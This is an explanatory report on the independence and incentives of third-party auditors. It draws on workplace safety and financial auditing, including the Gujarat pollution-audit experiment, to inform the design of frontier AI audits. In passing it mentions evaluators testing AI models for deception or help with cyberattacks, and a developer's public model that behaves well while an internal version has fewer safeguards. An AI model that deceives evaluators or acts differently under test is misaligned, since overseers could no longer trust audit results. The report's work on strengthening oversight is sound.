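# Independence and Incentives of Third-Party Auditors in AI and Workplace Safety

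## What third-party auditors do and why their independence matters

In a third-party audit, a body that is neither the company nor its customer examines the company's systems or practices against stated criteria. The most familiar kind covers the accounts of publicly traded companies. Factories commission similar audits of their safety arrangements. Six US artificial intelligence companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

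Workplace auditing has a long record that includes decades of injury counts, a number of field experiments and some disastrous failures, while AI auditing has barely begun. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed how frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, are assessed. It concluded that full auditing, as it defines the term, with deep access to non-public information, did not exist as of December 2025. Anyone designing AI audits therefore has good reason to study workplace auditing first.

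### The three roles

The audited company runs the systems or practices under examination. The auditor examines them and writes a report, and the relying party acts on the result. The relying party may be a regulator deciding where to send an inspector, a buyer choosing a supplier, an insurer setting a premium, a worker, or a member of the public. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, calls the same three parties the responsible party, the practitioner and the users.

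The relying party needs an auditor because it can't do the inspection itself. A clothing retailer can't walk through every sewing plant that supplies it, and a hospital that licenses a chatbot can't read the developer's internal test logs. For the same reason, the relying party usually can't check the auditor's report.

ICAEW notes that the audited company, the party relying on the audit, or both together may hire the auditor. Often the audited company chooses the auditor and pays the fee, an arrangement known as a company-pays audit. Independence matters more in this arrangement than when the relying party does the hiring, because the auditor depends for next year's work on the company whose faults it is supposed to find. *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* (Toffel, 2017) explains that for-profit monitors have reason to downplay problems, either to keep the client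 or to sell it other services.

Auditor shopping is choosing an auditor, or a report, because it is likely to be favourable. Auditors differ in strictness, and most probably apply their standards sincerely. If companies tend to choose the more lenient ones, the reports that reach relying parties become more favourable, even if no auditor lies.

One reply to this worry is that an auditor depends on its reputation. A report that no one believes is worthless to the company that paid for it, so an auditor known to be lenient should lose business. Brundage and colleagues make this argument, writing that auditors' reputations rest almost entirely on the quality and integrity of their work. The argument is good when relying parties can tell a careful auditor from a careless one. When they can't, the careless auditor can undercut the careful one because its costs are lower. Federal News Network's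 *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the commercial auditing firm A-LIGN, warns of this undercutting. A-LIGN would gain from rules that keep cheap rivals out, though that doesn't make the warning wrong.

### First-, second- and third-party audits

In a first-party audit, a company audits itself. In a second-party audit, a customer, or someone working for the customer, audits a supplier, typically to check that the supplier is keeping to the contract. In a third-party audit, the auditor is outside that relationship. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives AI examples of each. In-house AI ethics teams often do first-party audits. A public agency commissions a second-party audit when it has a product examined for bias as part of buying it. Facebook commissioned a third-party audit when it engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility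 to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar.

Yet Facebook hired the auditor in the Myanmar case, and Raji and colleagues point out that people disagree about how to classify such work. Some would call any hired consultant a third party, while others would deny that the work counts as external oversight because of who pays for it. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) classifies audits by purpose, so an outside consultant who audits on the company's behalf, for the company's own use, is doing a first-party audit. The term "third-party" therefore describes the auditor's position relative to the company, but doesn't settle whether the auditor is free to report what it finds.

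NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), guidance from a US Commerce Department agency, notes that internal evaluators have better access to the relevant material and that internal AI evaluation was then more mature than independent evaluation. NTIA still thought internal evaluation was unlikely to be enough, since people assessing their own organisation may be more forgiving. Their employer may also punish or obstruct them. According to Raji and colleagues, Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing critiques of large language models, which later became central to the company's product plans.

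In a second-party audit, the relying party controls the auditor, which removes the worst of the conflict of interest. *Auditor Independence and Outsourcing* (Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel, 2020) used proprietary data from a global apparel brand and found that second-party auditors outperformed independent third-party ones, contrary to the usual assumption. One plausible explanation is that auditors can fail through laziness as well as capture, and a brand can supervise its own staff more closely than an outside firm's. The data cover only one brand, so the result may not generalise. Second-party audits are also available only to relying parties with money and bargaining power, which excludes factory workers and people affected by an AI system they didn't buy.

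### Audit, certification, inspection and evaluation

An audit compares evidence with criteria and produces findings. The criteria may come from a law, an industry standard or the company's own published policy. *What Is Auditing?*, a primer from the American Society for Quality (ASQ), quotes the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition, which requires the process to be systematic, independent and documented.

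Certification is a formal statement, issued after an audit, that a company meets a standard. The main international standard for workplace safety is ISO 45001, and its counterpart for AI management is ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate is convenient because it reduces an audit to a single result, but a buyer who sees it doesn't learn which parts of the plant came close to failing. Accreditation is the formal approval of an auditor or certifier by a higher body.

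Government agencies count as third-party auditors under ISO wording that ERA, the European Union's railway agency, reproduces in its guidance. But an inspector's position is very different from that of an auditor the company hires. The company doesn't choose the inspector and can't switch to a more lenient one, and the inspector usually has a legal right to enter the workplace and start proceedings that can lead to a penalty. The drawback is that there are far more workplaces than inspectors.

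AI model evaluation is narrower than any of these. An evaluator gives a model tasks or questions and measures what it does, such as whether it will help plan a cyberattack or deceive its user under pressure. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any such measurement and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. In their scheme, an audit may draw on both, but it must provide assurance that a claim is accurate or that the company meets a standard. The nearest workplace comparison to an evaluation is a noise reading. A reading of 95 decibels describes the noise in one room, and an auditor would want to know much more before concluding that the factory protects its workers' hearing. Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of judging the whole from one part an "abstraction error". A developer could easily make this mistake by testing only the public version of a model,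 which may behave well while staff inside the company use another version with fewer safeguards.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Independence means freedom from ties or pressures that could change what the auditor looks for, finds or reports. An auditor can fail at any of these steps, by avoiding a part of the plant where problems would be unwelcome, by inspecting it but judging the evidence too leniently, or by recognizing a fault and leaving it out of the report.

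GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, divides auditor independence into two parts. Independence of mind, also called independence in fact, means that nothing compromises the auditor's professional judgement. Independence in appearance means that no circumstances would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to doubt the auditor's independence of mind. The SEC, the US stock market regulator, uses the same two parts in a rule it adopted in 2000, *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, with a reasonable investor as the outsider.

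The SEC regulates whether auditors appear independent because outsiders can rarely observe objectivity directly. Their confidence has to rest on things they can see, such as shareholdings, fees and former jobs. The SEC judges appearances from the viewpoint of a hypothetical investor who knows all the relevant facts, so a stray suspicion is not enough to show that an auditor lacks independence.

GAO lists circumstances that could compromise an auditor's independence. An audit firm may depend too heavily on one client's income. It may review a system it helped to design, or its senior staff may have known the client's managers for years. The client may threaten to replace the firm over a disagreement about its conclusions. GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards* gives a more everyday example: an auditor enrolled in a federal loan programme should not audit that programme.

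Under GAO's standards, when one party orders an audit and another is responsible for what is examined, the auditor needs to be independent only of the responsible party. For example, a state agency can hire an accountant to check a local government's figures even if the accountant has ties to the agency. The separation between the two parties is lost when a company pays for its own audit, because the company both orders the work and is responsible for what is examined.

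Independence in fact and independence in appearance can differ. An auditor who owns shares in the client might still report honestly, while one with no declared conflicts might soften a finding to avoid a dispute. In AI, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has put a lot of money and people into AI safety. GAO recognises ideological conviction as a possible source of bias, but this criticism concerns appearance. Showing that an evaluator shaded a result would take evidence about the result itself.

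AI auditors who refuse a developer's money can still face pressure from it because they need access to its models. Brundage and colleagues explain that developers take part voluntarily and largely set the terms, and that an evaluator who wants to test the next model needs to keep a good relationship with its developer. Many of the people with the right expertise also own shares in the companies concerned. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the developer they audit, and that everyone else on the team disclose any stake they have.

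### Process evidence and outcome measures

Even an independent auditor can examine the wrong thing. Process evidence shows that procedures, documents and controls exist and that people follow them. An outcome measure is a count or rate of what happened. ASQ's primer gives the example of a firm that follows its procedure for taking orders exactly, yet still has to change every order two or three times afterwards.

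A factory with metal presses might require workers to cut the power before clearing a jam. An auditor reads the rule, checks the training records and watches a worker lock the switch. This is process evidence, and it may all be in order. The outcome measure is the number of injuries per 100 workers, or more narrowly of lost-time injuries, which keep the worker away beyond the day they happen. If the night shift skips the lock to meet its quota, the presses will keep injuring people and the training records will look the same.

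An AI developer might have a policy that requires a set of safety tests and a senior manager's signature before any model is released. The auditor can confirm that the tests took place and that the manager signed. An outcome measure would be, for example, the number of times in a year that the system permanently deleted a customer's critical files. Test scores fall between compliance checks and outcome measures because they record real behaviour, but under test conditions. As Brundage and colleagues note, the worst behaviour an evaluator finds is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do.

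Auditors should examine process evidence as well as count harms. Harms can be counted only after someone is hurt. A small workshop can also go years without a serious injury through luck, and the company itself often does the counting. Process evidence can expose a missing machine guard before anyone is hurt. NTIA's suggested questions for an AI audit cover both process and outcomes, including whether a system's controls and performance are as the company claims.

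### Who does the work now

Three groups examine workplaces. Government inspectors, such as those from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, enforce the law. Certifiers audit safety management systems against ISO 45001 or similar standards. Supply-chain auditors check working conditions in factories on behalf of the brands that buy from those factories, and may work for the brand itself or for an outside firm.

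The AI side is tiny by comparison. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government-backed institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. Among the non-profits, they estimate that METR, which has tested models and reviewed developers' own risk assessments, had 21 to 50 people, and that Apollo Research, which focuses on deception by AI models, had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute was much larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It and its smaller US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Several of Brundage's co-authors work at METR or Apollo, so they know the field from inside and have a stake in its growth.

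The rest are commercial firms that have long sold conventional security audits to technology companies, including AI developers. Some now sell AI assurance as well. One is Schellman, whose chief executive, Desai (2026), argues in the Fortune piece *Schellman CEO* that the White House deal with AI companies has a giant loophole, and asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, but Schellman sells accredited assurance and would benefit from one possible answer.

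### Five conditions for belief

How much a relying party should believe an audit depends first on who picks the auditor, where the fee comes from, and whether the company can shop around for auditors. It also depends on how much of the result rests on the auditor's opinion rather than on measurements a second person could repeat, and on what the auditor may see and publish. Brundage and colleagues have proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" that grade audits partly by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

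A bad audit result may lead to a lost contract, a fine or a higher insurance bill. It may also have no consequences, in which case the company can ignore even an accurate report. Workplace safety has one financial penalty that doesn't require an auditor, called experience rating, which bases an employer's premium for workers' compensation (insurance against work injuries) on its own past claims.

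The fifth condition is that someone supervises the auditors, through methods such as accreditation and backchecks. In a backcheck, someone else repeats a measurement to test whether the auditor reported it truthfully. For AI, some proposals would have government license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check developers against safety standards. The licensing authority would then have to check whether the IVOs were doing their job.

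## How choosing and paying the auditor changes the report

An auditor who finds a violation must decide whether to include it in the report. A simple model compares what the auditor stands to lose by including it with what they stand to lose by leaving it out. The model assumes that auditors care only about money, which is unfair to most of them, but it shows whether a way of choosing and paying auditors encourages or discourages them from reporting violations, and how strongly.

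Reporting the violation may cost the auditor the client. Let q be the probability of that, and R the value of keeping the client. Concealing the violation carries the risk that someone will expose the concealment. Let p be the probability of exposure, and L the loss that would follow, including fines, lawsuits, lost business and perhaps a lost licence. On average, reporting costs the auditor qR and concealing costs pL. The auditor therefore gains by reporting only if

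pL ≥ qR.

Suppose keeping a client is worth $500,000 to an auditor, and an honest report has a 60% chance of losing that client. Honesty then costs the auditor $300,000 on average. If exposure would cost $2 million but has only a 5% chance, concealing a violation costs $100,000 on average, so the auditor comes out $200,000 ahead by leaving it out of the report. Honesty pays only if the chance of exposure exceeds 15%, since 15% of $2 million is $300,000. The penalty is four times what the client is worth, but it doesn't deter the auditor because the auditor will probably never have to pay it.

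An auditor with a conscience has another reason to report. The model can include this by subtracting an amount from the auditor's gain from concealment, although here that amount would have to exceed $200,000. Real choices are also less clear-cut. The auditor may be deciding whether a worn machine guard is a major or minor fault, and someone who wants to keep the client can choose "minor" without feeling dishonest.

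The model also starts after the auditor has found the violation. Looking for violations costs money, and an auditor who doesn't expect to report them has little reason to look.

### Which term each reform changes

Each of the usual reforms mainly changes one of the four terms. The last column of this table gives the value of that term at which honesty becomes profitable for the auditor, if the other three keep their values from the example.

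| Reform | Effect | Honesty pays at |
|---|---|---|
| Backchecks and other surprise checks on the auditor's work | Raises p | 15% or more |
| Heavier fines, legal liability, loss of licence | Raises L | $6 million or more |
| An outside body assigns the auditor, or the company can't end the contract early | Lowers q | 20% or less |
| Caps on revenue from one client, limits on selling it other services, cooling-off periods | Lowers R | About $167,000 or less |

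A cooling-off period is a minimum wait before an auditor may take a job with a company it has audited, or before a former employee of a company may audit that company. It belongs in the last row because a future job is one thing a client can offer an auditor.

Smaller changes can add up. If backchecks raise p to 10% and a longer contract cuts q to 40%, both sides of the inequality come to $200,000, so honest and dishonest reporting are equally profitable for the auditor.

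Paying auditors more can make their reports more or less honest, depending on who pays. A higher fee from the audited company gives the auditor more reason to please it. If an outside fund pays instead, and drops auditors who report falsely, a higher fee gives the auditor more to lose by lying.

A contract can also make the fee payable whatever the auditor finds. But as Brundage and colleagues point out, the auditor may still believe that next year's work depends on favourable findings.

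### Low first-year fees and the value of later ones

R is only the part of the client's future fees that exceeds what the auditor would have to spend to earn them. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*, argued that this surplus comes from the advantages an existing auditor has over a newcomer, and that competition to win it leads auditors to take a loss in the first year. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, set out the steps of this argument.

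The argument assumes that a company becomes cheaper to audit once the auditor has learned its systems. Say the audit costs the auditor $300,000 in the first year and $200,000 in each later year. Bidders know that the winner will have this advantage, so they compete for it by offering a low first-year fee. The winner might charge $200,000 in the first year, losing $100,000, and then recover the loss by charging $250,000 in each of the next two years. It can charge that much because changing auditors would also take the client time and effort.

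If this auditor finds a violation at the end of the first year, it has already lost the $100,000 whatever it reports, and it can recover the money only by keeping the client. The client knows this. A rule against low first bids wouldn't remove the client's leverage, which comes from the surplus the auditor would earn in later years.

DeAngelo also argues that an auditor with many clients has more reason to be honest, because one exposed deception puts all of them at risk. Simunic and Stein report that she calls this a "collateral bond" against cheating. In the model, suppose every client is worth the same amount R, and all the others leave an auditor who is caught. An auditor with n other clients then stands to lose L = nR, so honesty pays if n is at least q/p. With q at 60% and p at 5%, the auditor needs at least 12 other clients. The $2 million loss in the first example corresponds to only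 four other clients, which is too few to make honesty pay.

DeAngelo concluded that larger audit firms should be more independent. Arruñada's *Audit Quality* (2000) likewise treats spreading fee income across clients as the key private incentive for good auditing.

Simunic and Stein objected that no one had shown that auditing has a significant learning curve, which the whole mechanism depends on. They also found a gap in the companion paper, DeAngelo's *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981), which defines quality as the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach and report it. A large firm's bond gives it a reason to report the breaches it finds, but it is much less clear why the bond would make the firm better at finding them.

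The bond also depends on what the auditor's other clients want. A company that needs investors to believe its accounts will drop a disgraced auditor, but one that only wants a certificate at the lowest price may not mind the scandal, and may even prefer that auditor because it seems lenient.

### What financial auditing shows about fees and honesty

Accountants have long argued that fear of lawsuits and lost reputation is enough to keep them honest. *An Economic Analysis of Auditor Independence* (Antle, Griffin and colleagues, 1997), written for the profession's own body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, made this case and pointed to large litigation losses. In 1993 the six largest accounting firms spent more than $1 billion on judgments, settlements and legal defence. Litigation losses had also helped to bankrupt Laventhol & Horwath, once the seventh largest firm,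 in 1990.

The best evidence on this side comes from Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*. They pointed out that earlier researchers had looked for fee dependence across whole accounting firms when they should have looked at local offices, which win the clients and sign the reports. Measured by clients' sales, the biggest client of a large firm made up less than 0.2% of the firm's business nationwide, but an average client made up about 8% of its local office's business. If dependence makes auditors lenient, the leniency should show in these offices.

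Reynolds and Francis studied 2,439 US companies that were losing money or running short of cash in 1996, all audited by the largest audit firms. Auditors had given 224 of them a going-concern warning, a statement of substantial doubt that the company can survive the next year. After allowing for how distressed each company was, auditors were more likely to warn their most valuable clients, the opposite of what we would expect if they were protecting those clients. Reynolds and Francis attribute this to the greater danger of lawsuits and lost reputation when a large client's audit goes wrong. In the model's terms, L rises along with R, and can rise faster.

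This is evidence against the simple view that a big client always gets its way, but the study assumes that auditors report objectively on their smaller clients, so it can't detect leniency towards all clients. Going-concern warnings are also unusual because a missed one is easy to see. When a company collapses months after a clean report, the auditor's failure to warn is obvious, so p is high, whereas a missing machine guard may go unnoticed for years. The draft also dates from September 2000, before the collapse of the energy company Enron and then of its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Andersen was one of the firms in the study, and having an enormous amount to lose didn't prevent its failure.

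The profession's defense of consulting is weaker. By 1996 the six largest firms earned more than $9 billion a year from services other than auditing and a little over $6 billion from audits. About $1 billion of their consulting income came from public companies they also audited. Consulting adds to R because a client can take away both contracts at once. Antle and colleagues replied that an insurance broker had tracked 610 claims against the six firms, and that at most three alleged that other services had impaired independence. They added that a firm that already knows a client's processes can often advise it more cheaply.

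The savings may well be real. But the claims data don't show much about independence. Plaintiffs sue when they have lost money on bad accounts, and they can win by showing that the accounts were wrong and the auditor was careless. They have little reason to prove why the auditor was careless, which is harder. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 later restricted the services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit.

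Revenue caps are the bluntest way to limit R. Reynolds and Francis describe an Australian auditing standard that suggests one client should contribute no more than 15% of an office's fees. Brundage and colleagues give 10% and 15% of a firm's annual fees as the usual benchmarks.

The collateral bond gives a rough idea of how much such caps achieve. If no client provides more than 15% of the firm's income, the others together provide at least 85%, nearly six times as much. With q at 60%, honesty is then more profitable once the chance of exposure reaches about 11%. Under a 10% cap, that threshold falls to about 7%. Both thresholds are lower than 15%, but neither cap alone makes honesty more profitable for an auditor who faces a 5% chance of exposure.

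### Auditor shopping

A company can also get a better report without pressuring any auditor, by hiring several and publishing the report it likes best. Suppose each auditor independently has a 20% chance of missing a certain fault. The chance that three auditors all find it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so the company has a 49% chance of getting at least one report that omits the fault. With five auditors, that chance rises to 67%. Every auditor has worked honestly, but a reader who sees only the published report will think the chance of a miss was 20%.

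This calculation assumes that auditors make mistakes independently. If they all use the same checklist, which may leave out the faulty machine, they will all find the fault or all miss it, and hiring more of them won't help the company. Shopping for an auditor helps the company most when auditors differ. It costs even less when they differ in strictness, because a company that already knows which auditor is lenient needs to hire only that one.

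Shopping for an auditor affects both q and R in the model. An auditor who reports honestly is more likely to lose the client when a more lenient auditor is available. Auditors can also attract business by being lenient, so one who reports a violation may lose both this client and future clients who want a lenient auditor.

A ban on shopping for a favorable auditor would be hard to enforce, because companies change auditors for many good reasons. Disclosure seems more promising. If a company had to register each audit before it began, and publish the number of audits it had commissioned along with the results, readers could at least see, for example, that a clean report was one of five.

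### The Gujarat experiment

The fullest test of what happens when a company no longer chooses or pays its auditor took place at factories in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the test with the state's pollution regulator over two years and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat had required audits since 1996, when its High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams had to hold the right degrees and renew their certificates every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could audit the same plant more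 than three years in a row. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate, and the regulator could then void that auditor's reports on all its other plants.

L was therefore very large on paper, but p was close to zero because the regulator thought the reports were useless and hardly read them. The rule on changing auditors didn't help much either, perhaps because the next plant also wanted a lenient auditor. Plants that gave a figure paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while the work would have cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Auditors and plants both told the researchers that a plant could get a report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or roughly $200 to $300. At that price the auditor often didn't take all the measurements.

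The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had these parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
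- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced return visits to backcheck a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges belonged to a separate class of auditor and could not compete for these plants.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

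Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had no warning, and the results didn't affect their pay. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' reports in both groups with independent readings. The table shows the share of pollution readings above the legal limit, calculated from their estimates.

| | True violation rate (backchecks) | Violation rate auditors reported |
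|---|---|---|
| Old system | 44% | 16% |
| New system | 39% | 33% |

Auditors chosen and paid by the plants reported only about a third of the violations, while auditors under the new system reported about six in seven.

The false readings tended to fall just below the legal limit, which was 150 milligrams per cubic metre for suspended particles in chimney gas. Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, and only 7% were above it. In the backchecks, 19% of readings were in that band and 59% were above the limit. If the bunching had an innocent cause, such as plants cleaning up exactly as much as the law required, the backchecks would have bunched there too. The backchecks also showed more very clean plants than the audits did, so it seems that auditors who hadn't measured anything wrote down a safe number. Under the new system, 39% of auditors'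 readings still fell in the band, compared with 14% of backchecks.

Individual audit firms reported more truthfully under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared the reports each of these 15 firms filed under the two systems and found that a firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new one.

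Changing auditors' incentives had a large effect in Gujarat, whereas it would have had little if their bias were unconscious and fixed. This bears on an argument by the psychologist Max Bazerman and colleagues, cited by Duflo and colleagues, that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. But random assignment also weakened the ties between auditor and plant, so the result doesn't show that changing incentives would have been effective with those ties in place.

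### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms together because the sample was too small to test each one separately. Assignment and the central fund lowered q, backchecks raised p, and accuracy pay raised L. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these changes contributed to the improvement.

Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the money mattered. But the timing of the change wasn't random, so something else might have caused the jump. Auditors under the old system also became more accurate soon after a backcheck, apparently because they realised that someone might be looking. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

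They also give good reasons to think that the parts depend on each other. Without backchecks, auditors would be free to pocket the higher pay or pass some of it back to the plant. Without random assignment, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with backchecks. Even a randomly assigned auditor can't measure pollution properly if the fee doesn't cover the laboratory costs.

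### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance.

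Pollution fell clearly, but the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. The fall came from the dirtiest plants, most of which remained over the limit. Truthful reports changed behaviour where plants expected to be penalised, and the dirtiest plants had good reason to expect it. When its own inspectors found a plant at up to one and a half times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% for plants above ten times the limit.

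The average also depends on a few very high readings at plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They believe the high readings were genuine, since those plants had long records of violations, but the size of the fall is less certain than the improvement in reporting.

The researchers estimate an extra cost of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the backcheckers might have begun to collude with the auditors.

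The experiment's largest limitation for workplace safety and AI is that it measured pollution. A second technician can return to the same chimney with the same instrument and compare readings. Repeating an auditor's judgement that supervisors take safety seriously is far harder, so backchecking it would give a much weaker p. The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to who chooses, pays and checks them, but it provides no evidence about injuries.

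In a companion report with the same title, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) recommended that the regulator assign auditors at random, hire outside experts for backchecks and set fixed payments. They still knew of no market in which the audited party didn't hire its own auditor, so the state had not made the change permanent when they published. It is less clear whether the regulator adopted the recommendations later.

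### More inspections at the same kind of plant

The researchers also tested whether more government inspections would reduce pollution in Gujarat, as truthful audits had, in an experiment that ran alongside the audit trial. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports the full results. The experiment doubled inspections at a random set of plants, from an average of about two visits a year to four. The extra visits were assigned at random and carried out by recently retired staff of the regulator.

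An earlier version of the paper reports that these plants were more than twice as likely as others to be cited for breaking pollution standards. Yet the plants only slightly increased their compliance.

Duflo and colleagues think poor targeting is the best explanation. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. The extra visits were random, so many went to plants that were unlikely to face a serious penalty. Using a model based on the experiment, they estimate that inspections targeted by the regulator lead to three times as much clean-up as the same number of random ones.

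This is in tension with the audit trial, where random backchecks seem to have worked well. But the backchecks targeted auditors, while the inspections targeted plants. A random backcheck makes every auditor worry about every reading, and a false reading can directly cost the auditor money. A random inspection at a slightly dirty plant mostly leads to a letter. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Honest audits could supply some of that information.

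### Frontier AI developers as clients

Frontier AI auditors have very few potential clients. Losing one of 200 factories barely affects a workplace safety auditor's income, but an AI auditor that loses one of a handful of developers may have to lay people off. R is therefore large compared with the AI auditor's other income.

This makes the usual revenue caps hard to meet. A firm that audits only frontier developers, and earns the same from each, needs at least seven clients to stay within a 15% cap and ten to stay within a 10% cap. Even if it won all six of the US companies that have agreed to hire auditors, each would provide about 17% of its income. Brundage and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that AI may need a higher cap. A higher cap would be possible to meet, but it would also allow the dependence it is meant to prevent.

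An auditor that one developer pays $5 million a year could also meet a 15% cap by earning about $28 million from other clients, or a 10% cap by earning $45 million. A large accounting or security firm could do this easily, but a non-profit with 20 specialists couldn't, so a strict cap would move work away from some of the people who know most about testing frontier models.

A large firm could hire the specialists as subcontractors, which Brundage and colleagues expect to be common. The cap would then have to apply to the subcontractor too. Otherwise, the people who do the testing could depend on one developer for most of their income, even if the firm that signs the report has hundreds of clients.

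The collateral bond is weak for the same reason. An auditor who serves all six companies could lose the other five if its leniency were exposed. If it would lose all five, and q is still 60%, honesty is more profitable once the chance of exposure reaches 12%. For an auditor with two clients, the chance must reach 60%. Both figures assume that the other developers would drop an auditor who had been too lenient with a competitor, and it isn't obvious that they would.

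The chance of exposure is probably low at present. Brundage and colleagues describe contracts that developers and evaluators negotiate privately, under strict confidentiality, and public reports that sometimes don't name the evaluator. An outsider who doesn't know who ran a test, or how, can't repeat it. A developer may also have updated its model by the time of a backcheck, a difficulty the Gujarat researchers didn't have because a textile plant is much the same ten days after an audit. A fair backcheck would require the developer to keep an exact copy of the version the auditor tested.

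Private contracts also make it easy for a developer to hire several evaluators and describe only the results it likes. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement partly for this reason. A group of evaluators formed the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Under its first standard, payment should not depend on the results, and evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer. Disclosure lets readers see how much an evaluator depends on a developer, but it doesn't reduce that dependence.

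Cooling-off periods are hard to require because few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them. Many of those people have recently worked for a developer, and a long wait would exclude them when auditors are hardest to find. Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise in which a recent employee can work on a narrow technical part of an audit but can't lead it. This seems sensible for people who come from developers, but it does less about auditors who hope to join one later, for whom a future job at the company may be worth more than the audit fee.

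Limits on other services are easier to apply. Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between audits and work such as consulting, but they note that other work can help a firm stay under a revenue cap. A firm can keep those boundaries and still use consulting to stay under the cap if it sells the consulting to companies it doesn't audit.

Some evaluators take no money from developers, and for them R is largely access to the next model. Most of these reforms don't change that. Having an outside party assign auditors, as in Gujarat, would lower q whatever form R takes, as long as the developer couldn't refuse its assigned auditor. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business, which is surely the case with a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular way of paying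 auditors, but they list several that would avoid direct dependence, including industry levies and payment by insurers. They urge progress on these alternatives by the end of 2026, before company-paid audits become the industry norm.

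## When the auditor's opinion replaces evidence

Unlike the pollution readings in Gujarat, many of a safety auditor's verdicts are matters of opinion. A standard may call for "adequate" means of escape without defining "adequate", so the auditor has to decide what counts. If a colleague visits the next week and disagrees, that doesn't show the auditor lied, because the two may simply have different opinions.

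By contrast, a rule might require every floor to have two exits, both unlocked whenever anyone is inside. An auditor can still misjudge whether a building complies, for instance by not trying a door handle, but anyone else can go and try it.

Even precise standards leave room for opinion. Auditors choose which machines and records to sample, and they decide whether a fault is major or minor and whether the manager's explanation is good enough. The client usually has a view on each of these decisions and is often present when the auditor makes them.

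### How honest auditors come to favour clients

*The impossibility of auditor independence* (Bazerman and two co-authors, 1997) argues that even honest auditors can't be impartial while the client's management hires and pays them. It attributes this to self-serving bias. People readily accept evidence for a conclusion they want and look hard for flaws in evidence against it, without noticing. They also worry less about harming a statistical victim than someone they know, and a safety auditor may know the plant manager but has probably never met the worker who will be injured.

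*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals become compromised without realizing it. Suppose an auditor accepts a weak excuse for a missing machine guard. Rejecting the same excuse a year later would mean admitting the first decision was wrong.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports the most direct test on working auditors. The participants were 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one, a sports retailer had sold memberships lasting one year, three years or a lifetime, and had counted all $1.28 million in fees as income at once. Half the auditors read that the company had hired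 them, and the other half read that an outside investor had.

Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The gap is modest, but small biases add up over a whole audit. If a clean report needed three such approvals, each decided independently, the company's auditors would issue one about 2.4% of the time and the investor's about 0.9%.

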